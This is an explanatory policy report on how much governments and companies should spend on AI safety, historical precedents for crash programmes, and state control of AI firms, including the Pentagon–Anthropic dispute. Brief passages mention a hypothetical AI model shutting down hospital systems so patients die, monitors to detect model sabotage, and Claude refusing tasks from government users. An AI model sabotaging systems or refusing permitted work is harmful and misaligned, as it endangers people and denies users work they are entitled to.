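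1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

American GDP per head is about $85,000, so $100,000 is roughly 14 months of income. Spread over ten years, it comes to $10,000 a year, or 12% of income, and over 20 years it comes to about 6%. The calculation excludes any value for future generations. Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he accepts that nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

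Being willing to pay $100,000 to remove a risk is no reason to pay it for research that might fail. Jones's model therefore includes how well the money works. A typical person divides this period's income between consumption and safety. At the end of the period, a catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens, and safety spending lowers the chance that it does. The person should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. That gives the key equation:

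s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones first uses deliberately low values for δ and η, 1% and 0.01. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

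In practice η changes as spending grows, because the easiest improvements come first. Jones's full model replaces it with a formula for the risk that remains after spending x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. α measures how quickly spending removes that share. To make α easier to think about, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on safety, and calls this fraction ξ. The model also discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes that each extra dollar of consumption is worth less to people who already consume a lot.

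| Assumption | Baseline | Alternatives | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at baseline | | | 15.8 |
| Risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0.5% or 2% | 8.3 or 23.2 |
| Share money can remove (φ) | 50% | 20% or 80% | 5.9 or 20.8 |
| Effect of a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 20% or 80% | 7.2 or 12.5 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million or $15 million | 8.3 or 20.2 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 or 20 | 16.9 or 10.2 |
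| Future people counted | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the best amount to spend, as it does when ξ rises to 80%, because less money is needed to achieve most of the reduction in risk. Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks between zero and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them, but zero in 33%.

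In the model, optimal spending is zero when the risk is low or when money does little to reduce it. It is zero if the risk, δ₀, is 0.1% and everything else stays at baseline. It is also zero if ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, is below about 15%. Optimal spending therefore ranges from zero to trillions of dollars across values of ξ that no experiment could narrow down, because no country will spend a year's GDP on AI safety to measure it.

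Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even higher figure. They find that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe, even at the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of the danger. But no research programme can offer that certainty. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people without asking whether it would have a reason to.

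### Whether the money would work

Ministers are choosing between budgets of millions and billions of dollars, so it is more useful to them to calculate the value of a small reduction in risk. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, then for about 340 million Americans, lowering the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion. IFP's $84 million testing centre would pay for itself if a year of its work lowered the chance by one in 40 million.

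That bar is so low that almost any project would clear it, even a useless one if its supporters were slightly too optimistic. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that $200 million a year is enough for the whole field, but it is a poor way to choose projects. Funders need evidence of which methods make models behave better. While that is uncertain, the Alignment Project's 60 modest grants make more sense than one very large grant would, because the institute can give more to whatever works.

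The field also could not absorb the larger sums. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, which would pay for 290,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, including computing. AI safety probably has one or two thousand full-time researchers. If that number started at 1,500 and doubled every year, it would take more than seven years to reach 290,000. If the money arrived sooner, much of it would go to higher salaries for the same people, or to existing projects relabelled as safety research. AI agents could loosen this limit by doing some of the research, as long as people could check the results.

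Even with a small budget, hiring enough technical staff is difficult. IFP assumes that each technical employee would earn about $195,000, near the top of the normal federal pay scale, and cost $350,000 in total. The centre would need special authority to pay its senior researchers more. Obernolte's bill also caps the number of technical experts the centre could hire. In June he proposed an amendment to remove the cap, but he withdrew that one too.

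Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Researchers began training models on human feedback partly to make them follow people's intentions, and this also helped turn the models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. If safety funding makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, it leaves less time to prepare. In Jones's model, a country that has five years instead of ten spends a slightly larger share of its income each year and still ends up with a higher risk (0.78% rather than 0.67%).

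Gan finds that a regulator who fixes safety's share of computing power before knowing how well safety research works loses little in most of his tests, but can lose more if the research also advances capability. Public funders can reduce this risk by favouring work with less commercial use, such as secure test environments or monitors that detect sabotage. They will sometimes guess wrong, because a tool that explains why a model fails can also help engineers improve it.

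### Who should pay

AI companies have a strong duty to pay for safety research because they create the risk and can afford to reduce it. A group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Companies also have the unreleased models that safety researchers most need to study. But they will spend too little without a rule or a subsidy, because a company that spends an extra $1 billion on safety bears the whole cost, while nearly all the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

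Making companies pay for safety research still has a cost for the public. Gan compares serving customers less with slowing research on more capable models as ways for a company to free up computing power for safety. In his scenario, taking the computing power from customers, mostly at the start, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. Slowing capability research becomes the cheaper choice once that research uses a large enough share of the company's computing power, and Gan thinks one leading company may already have passed that point, based on its 2026 accounts.

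Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety. A 1% levy on the roughly $650 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise $6.5 billion, more than 30 times current public spending on safety. The levy would make the industry fund safety research without letting it choose the researchers.

Governments have a similar problem with one another, since every country benefits if one of them pays for a discovery that makes AI safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk is worth $690 million to Britain's 69 million people and about $82 billion to the world. If Britain counts only the benefit to its own people, it will turn down a $1 billion project that would achieve this, even though the world would gain 82 times that amount. Countries can make such projects affordable by sharing the cost, as the Alignment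 Project's backers do on a small scale. Free-riding is still a weak excuse for current budgets, because the $690 million benefit to Britain alone is several times what it spends on AI safety in a year.

### What money can buy this year

A government can rent computing power, hire outside evaluators and extend grants to established researchers within months. The Alignment Project made its first awards about seven months after it was announced. In the United States, IFP points out that NIST's leaders could move money to the testing centre from the agency's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could lend staff or pay the centre to run tests for them.

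These are temporary fixes. Borrowed experts eventually return to their employers, and a fund for one-off expenses cannot pay salaries for years. Permanent growth depends on the budget cycle. Even if the White House requests the full $84 million in its next budget, for fiscal 2028, and Congress agrees promptly, the money will not arrive until October 2027. The centre would then have to recruit people and obtain security clearances for some of them.

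Good tests also take time to build, but IFP expects many of them to last for years with only minor updates. It therefore makes sense to hire more engineers at the start and later move them to running the tests. Gan similarly concludes that a company should spend proportionally more on safety research as a whole at the beginning of a period of rapid progress, because knowledge gained early lowers every later risk.

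Of the things safety funding can buy, a larger supply of researchers takes the longest. Fellowships can move physicists and software engineers into the field within a year or so, but fellows need experienced supervisors, who are already scarce. New doctoral places take longer. A student who starts in autumn 2027 will probably finish in 2031 or later, and some forecasters expect AGI to have arrived by then.

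## How public spending could grow as AI nears human level

Governments can raise spending on a technology much faster than the normal budget cycle suggests, but they seldom do so just because the technology is improving. After Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 research grant. The full-scale American effort began only in December 1941, the month Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), and expects the US government to react to AGI just as late and suddenly.

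### What has opened public budgets before

The United States funded the Moon landings because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, which launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 and sent the first man into space in April 1961. That same month, President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets to the Moon. NASA could answer quickly because it had been considering a crewed landing since 1959, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Funding rose tenfold within a few years, to about $42 billion a year in today's money, as Dreier (2026) shows in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. It peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and then fell steeply.

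War removes most of the usual limits on public spending. In 1943 and 1944 the United States spent more than 40% of its GDP on defence, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion in total and took up roughly 1% of federal spending in its peak year. Congressional leaders approved the money without knowing what it was for. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt's science adviser had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, and secrecy hid the overruns.

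Governments can spend even faster in a disaster. The American government began awarding contracts for Covid-19 vaccines in March 2020 and soon put the work under a programme called Operation Warp Speed. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, according to *The Funding*, an account by the GAO, Congress's auditor. But Congress approved more than $2 trillion of emergency relief within weeks of the first lockdowns, over 100 times as much as the vaccines cost in their first year.

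Economic motives have produced weaker and slower responses. The closest precedent is energy research after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, although the US government was then trying to avoid a loss rather than pursue a gain. Spending peaked in 1980 and fell through the rest of the decade as oil became cheap again. In 1986 the government also closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had created to back fuel projects too risky for industry.

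Most of the table's GDP shares come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a study for Congress. The table's last column assumes that American GDP is now about $32 trillion a year. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) used about $30.5 trillion, and prices and output have both risen since. Output alone grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

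| Pressure | Precedent | Trigger and peak | Time to peak | Peak year, % of GDP | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Apollo | First man in space, 1961, to 1966 | 5 years (9 from Sputnik) | 0.4 | $128 billion |
| War | Manhattan Project | Pearl Harbor, 1941, to 1944 | 3 years | 0.4 | $128 billion |
| Disaster | Operation Warp Speed | Pandemic, 2020, to early 2021 | 1 year | 0.09 | $30 billion |
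| Economic motive | Energy research | Oil embargo, 1973, to 1980 | 7 years | 0.1 | $32 billion |

Some of these figures depend on what they include. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 as the year of highest spending, while Stine gives 1946. The 0.09% for vaccines covers only the first year's commitments. Some accounts double Apollo's 2.2% share of the federal budget because they count all of NASA, which took about 4.4% in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*.

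Stine explains why energy research never received as much money as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Both programmes had a single, clear goal, and the government was the customer for the result. Energy research had to serve several goals at once and produce something that private buyers wanted. AGI is more like energy research on both counts, because experts cannot agree on what would count as having built it, and most of the customers would be businesses. But as with Apollo, people fear a rival, which is why supporters of a crash programme talk so much about China.

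The economic motive could raise spending without a crash programme or a vote in Congress on AGI, because agencies might buy AI services to do work their staff do now. Suppose the federal government spends $300 billion a year on pay and benefits for civilian employees and moves a tenth of that to AI contracts. Its spending on AI would rise by $30 billion a year, about seven times what it spends on AI research.

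### The proposals for a crash programme

In its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. The commission defined AGI as a system that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI.

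The commissioners asked Congress to authorise and fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. These would protect the programme from the annual budget fights that have held up the Genesis Mission. The commissioners also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing. A manufacturer with a DX order for chips or transformers has to fill it before its ordinary orders. The recommendation didn't include an estimate of the programme's cost.

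Two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposed several parallel programmes in a memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. The memo argued that AGI depends on more than hardware, so the country could try different approaches. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge, as in Operation Warp Speed. A steering committee would have six months to get the programmes going, and a national infrastructure bank would attract private capital with cheap loans, guarantees and share purchases.

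The memo also asked the National Security Council for options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that others had turned against the United States. It called its plans affordable but gave no total cost. Running several projects at once would reduce the risk of committing everything to a bad idea, but it would also divide the supply of chips, which matters a great deal if the method that succeeds is the one that uses the most chips.

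The Foundation for American Innovation proposed a cheaper alternative in its advice on the AI Action Plan. Private companies would do the building, while the government would use emergency powers to speed up supplies of parts, lend money for power plants and open "Special Compute Zones" on federal land. This would put much less public money at risk but give the government much less say over what the companies built.

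Congress has not funded a crash programme. The main request in the commission's next annual report, published in November 2025, was for a quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

### Aschenbrenner's forecast against events

Aschenbrenner predicted state involvement in the most detail. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, their core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the arrangement might look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than outright nationalisation.

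His argument rests on three claims. He says private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies without help from intelligence agencies. He also says the most powerful weapon in the world should not be left to a chief executive. Finally, someone will have to decide in a fast-moving crisis whether to delay a training run for safety while a rival catches up, and he thinks a government should do it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to his essay, accepts that AGI may come soon and matter enormously to the military, but disputes that a state takeover would follow.

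Two and a half years later, he looks roughly right about official attention. The NSA began testing models in summer 2026, and by October the director of national intelligence was leading a task force on AI. He also expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached that annual rate by July 2026.

The forecast trillions in public spending and the merger of AI companies have not happened so far. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Genesis Mission, which is about a thousandth of one trillion dollars. The companies signed a joint safety accord, but they still compete for customers, staff and chips. A secret programme may exist, though a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be hard to hide. The forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true.

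So far, events fit the reply to Aschenbrenner better than his own account. American officials have found they can test models, delay releases and threaten companies with export controls without paying for the models. That gives them little reason to ask Congress for money to build their own, unless they start to doubt that companies can protect their work or stay ahead of China.

### What Apollo-sized spending would buy

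An AI programme with Apollo's peak share of GDP would cost about $128 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from about $650 billion at the start of the year, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Taking the middle of that range,

730 ÷ 128 ≈ 5.7

The four companies are investing nearly six times the $128 billion a year that an Apollo-sized programme would spend. They invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, which is about $128 billion every eight weeks. Even if Congress matched NASA's full peak share of GDP, 0.8% or $256 billion, the companies would still be investing almost three times as much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts total AI capital spending, including by other investors, at close to $1 trillion a year.

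Berg and Ho, also writing for Epoch AI, estimated in July 2025 how much compute a national project could buy. They assumed $244 billion a year for three years, which was NASA's peak share of GDP at the time, and a training run of 100 days:

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

The 0.8 is the share of spending that goes to hardware. The 3.99 covers three years of purchases, assuming a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. A dollar's worth of the benchmark chips performs 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. The 0.4 accounts for chips being idle much of the time while they wait for data, and the 2 accounts for faster, less precise arithmetic.

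They also tried a second method, which projected Nvidia's sales forward and assumed that the project took over most of the AI chips in the country. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2023, and could perform roughly 3 × 10^29 operations. Based on both results, they chose a headline figure of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

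A programme that started now would miss that date by a couple of years, because the first calculation needs three years of purchases. More money would not remove every delay, because engineers have to run a series of smaller experiments before they risk a run that size. If the trigger were a war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, there might be few chips to buy even if Congress approved all the money the project requested.

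American companies are already investing about three times the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho estimated for the whole project, so much of this compute will probably exist anyway, divided among competitors. A government's main contribution could be to combine it. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have, even if construction did not speed up.

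Extra money might therefore buy less than it seems to. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. In a market that tight, a government using a DX rating would mostly take chips from private customers. Hospitals and software companies would wait longer for their chips, and American AI as a whole would grow little.

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on factories to make uranium and plutonium, and only 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb (Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). An AGI programme would probably also spend most of its budget on physical infrastructure, such as chips, buildings and power stations. But if Congress reserved even 4% of $128 billion for safety research, that would provide about $5 billion a year, roughly 25 times what public programmes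 worldwide now spend on it.

### Why the money might not come

US federal debt held by the public is about as large as a year's GDP, compared with roughly a third of GDP at Apollo's peak. The annual deficit is close to 6% of GDP, and an Apollo-sized programme would add 0.4 percentage points unless Congress cut something else. This level of borrowing is a serious obstacle to a programme that has to compete with health care and pensions for funding every year. It matters much less in an emergency, as in 2020, when Congress let the deficit reach about 15% of GDP during the pandemic.

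Private investment is probably a bigger obstacle to public spending. Kennedy could not have relied on a company to reach the Moon, but four companies are already paying to develop AI, and a member of Congress can reasonably ask why taxpayers should fund it too. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2023) found that business funds 73% of American research and development, and that federal investment had levelled off over the previous 30 years while business investment accelerated. This argument against public funding is weaker for safety research, though fewer lobbyists work on safety than on data centres.

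Falling share prices could raise or lower public spending. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq index dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). A crash gives governments reasons to spend less, because it makes AI look overhyped and reduces tax revenue. But it could also lead companies to ask for public loans and guarantees to finish their data centres. If the four largest investors cut their spending by a quarter, the gap would be about $180 billion a year, more than an entire Apollo-sized programme.

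Voters are also wary of rapid AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while only 8% think it is developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A politician who promised to use public money to build AGI faster would be disagreeing with most of the electorate.

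However, these polls asked about the speed and danger of AI, not about budgets. Someone who wants AI to slow down might still support spending on testing or on help for people who lose their jobs. Spending also doesn't always follow public opinion. Polls in the 1960s often found that Americans thought the government was spending too much on space, but Congress funded Apollo anyway. The polls therefore count most heavily against capability spending in normal times, when no frightening event has shifted public attention.

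### Three ways it could go

If AI improves steadily without a disaster or a sudden Chinese lead, public money will probably go to capability first. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy already have programmes, contractors and allies in Congress, and can ask for a little more each year. If federal spending on AI research doubled every three years from $4.2 billion, it would reach about $17 billion after six years, or around 0.05% of today's GDP. Energy research received about twice that share at its peak in 1980. Safety budgets would also grow, but from a much lower base.

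Spending on relief for workers could overtake federal spending on AI research without a new law, because unemployment insurance pays out automatically. If AI put two million more Americans on benefits of $450 a week for 26 weeks, it would cost $23.4 billion, more than five times what the federal government currently spends on AI research. So if AI progresses steadily, public spending could start with grants for supercomputers, but most of the money could eventually go to households.

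In the second scenario, an AI model shuts down hospital systems in several states for weeks, and patients die. Public money would go first to safety in a broad sense, including emergency repairs, cyber-defence and tests of other models. The same share of GDP that went to Operation Warp Speed would now be $30 billion, about 150 times what governments spend on AI safety in a year. Few AI safety researchers are available to hire, so most of the money would go to security contractors and hospital computer departments. If the attack closed businesses, workers might also get relief, as they did during the pandemic.

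The harm would have to be severe to bring a large new safety budget. The break-ins of July 2026 were alarming, but they led to voluntary guidance and demands for reports instead. An incident could also lead to regulation instead of spending. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators tightened the requirements for nuclear plants, which cost the industry far more than it cost the government. An AI disaster might similarly lead Congress to pass a licensing law and cut capability programmes.

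The third scenario begins with intelligence reports that a Chinese laboratory has automated AI research and is pulling ahead. The government would almost certainly put capability first, as many participants did in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. Spending could approach $128 billion a year in less time than Apollo took, because the government could take over contracts for data centres already under construction. Protecting the work from spies would come next. Safety researchers would have to argue for time and chips inside a secret programme whose purpose was speed, and relief for workers would come last.

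A surprise from China does not always lead to more public spending. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones in some tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and commentators called it a Sputnik moment, but Congress did not fund a crash programme. American companies responded by building more. A breakthrough would probably release public money only if officials believed that the companies could not match it on their own. Officials would find that hard to judge. Anyone with a radio could hear Sputnik, but a laboratory can hide a model or exaggerate what it can do.

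| | Steady progress | Serious incident | Rival's breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of money | Capability | Safety and repairs | Capability |
| Later use | Relief for workers | Relief, if businesses close | Security, then safety |
| Possible yearly sum | $17 billion after six years | $30 billion within a year | $128 billion within five years |
| Early signs in Congress | Small increases to existing programmes | An emergency spending bill | Multi-year contracts and a larger secret budget |
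| Signs elsewhere | More benefit claims from office workers | Agencies order models offline | DX ratings for chips, and researchers who stop publishing |

The sums are illustrative, based on the precedents, and the scenarios could overlap. If investigators traced the hospital attack to a Chinese open-weight model, for example, some members of Congress would demand better defences and others would demand a faster American programme. The White House's budget request for fiscal 2028, due in February 2027, should give an early indication of which scenario is more likely. A request for authority to sign multi-year AI contracts would point towards a race, while larger sums for existing programmes would suggest that officials expect steady progress.

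A secret programme would be harder to spot, though a drop in published research could hint at one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so an outsider might learn more from tracking where AI chips go.

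## Government control of AI companies: contracts, shareholdings and nationalisation

A government can direct AI development without a programme of its own by gradually taking control of the companies that already do the work. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay about the United States, considers a takeover unlikely in an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding. It expects officials to adopt one means of control after another as their security worries grow.

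| Degree of control | What the state could order | What it could not order |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | Terms of use for the models it buys | A company to accept the terms |
| Security requirements | Staff vetting and secure sites for classified work | The same from companies that decline such work, without another legal power |
| Compulsory powers | Priority for defence orders | Probably not a redesigned model, though this is unsettled |
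| Shareholding | Whatever its votes or special rights cover | Most daily decisions, if it holds a minority |
| Joint public-private project | Goals, sites and access, as the contract allows | Companies to join |
| Full nationalisation | Almost anything the company does | Researchers to stay |

The best-known compulsory power is the US Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other work. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by jhallard, points out that past presidents have mostly used the act to redirect physical goods, such as medical supplies during the pandemic. It fits AI models less well because, under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can usually reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale. The government could probably get priority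 access to an existing model, but it is much less clear that it could make a company train a new version with fewer limits.

Full nationalisation would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Buying a company worth $1 trillion would cost nearly eight times as much as a year of an Apollo-sized crash programme. The company's researchers could still resign after the takeover.

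### Public shares

A shareholding can give a government little control or a great deal. The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. The U.S. government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel pays no dividends but gives it a veto over certain decisions. The administration used that share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. China's government has used similar shares, often of only 1%, to gain influence over units of technology companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

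Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the American government should own half of each large AI company. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites reports that senior Trump officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. It opposes both ideas because a government that owned part of an AI company could influence what the company's models tell people. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has similarly warned against "Central Government AI".

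Part-ownership would also give the state a reason to regulate gently. If a safety review delayed a model and cost the company $10 billion in profit, a government that owned half the company would lose $5 billion. This conflict of interest matters less if the aim is to raise income for the public, though a stake without votes could do that just as well. If the aim is control, the state could instead hold a golden share with a veto over a few named decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. That would be cheaper than buying half the company and would leave the state with less to lose from strict rules.

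### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most important test of government control of AI companies so far began with the terms of a government purchase. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under rules that eventually allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still barred the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a person deciding.

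In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) noted the contradiction in treating the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

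Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond first. The law in her case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The company could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The law also gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

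The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the other law, passed in 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can meet this definition without any bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to stop hostile actors who use deception. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, fears that officials could now treat ordinary licensing terms as a security risk.

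In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority also rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. It gave two practical reasons for the Pentagon's distrust: Claude's refusal of tasks from government users, and a dispute over whether the restrictions covered a military operation already under way.

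The first reason looks weak given the California record. The incident that government lawyers stressed in that record involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix it. The second reason is more serious. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use, but a commander cannot wait for a supplier to interpret its contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

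On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court takes the case, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it.

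### Who had leverage over whom

The Pentagon's contract gave it little leverage because Anthropic could afford to lose the money, which was up to $200 million over two years. Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic was far more dangerous, because the company rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the military. Read literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from the computers it runs on. The government later retreated, and when Lin asked about the ban at a hearing, a government lawyer said it was no longer part of the case, Lawfare reported.

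Anthropic's leverage came from the quality of its models. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, so it probably did not fear imminent sabotage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote the memo that described the company as hostile, then emailed Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

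A good model gives a company less leverage if the government can buy a similar one elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If all the leading companies had insisted on the same two restrictions, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try the Defense Production Act.

American officials have found it much easier to stop an AI company from selling than to make it sell on their terms. The Pentagon did not get an unrestricted Claude. Excluding a supplier punishes it but does not give the state its product, and neither court ordered Anthropic to change its terms. The export controls of June 2026, however, ended public access to two of the company's models at once.

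AI companies have also helped make the case for state control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that when Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability, it accepted that some models are too consequential to launch like ordinary products. If they are, voters can reasonably ask why a company should decide who gets them.

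### One project or several

Some people propose putting all frontier AI development into one government-led project. Supporters say a single project would be easier to protect from spies and would stop American companies from racing one another. They also argue that pooling the companies' chips could lengthen the lead over China, leaving more time to pause at a dangerous moment, and that an elected government would decide how to use the result. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, says the United States should plan for nationalisation in case AGI development threatens the constitutional order.

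Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising AGI development would probably do more harm than good. One project would have fewer security systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks earlier. The government could instead impose strict security on several companies.

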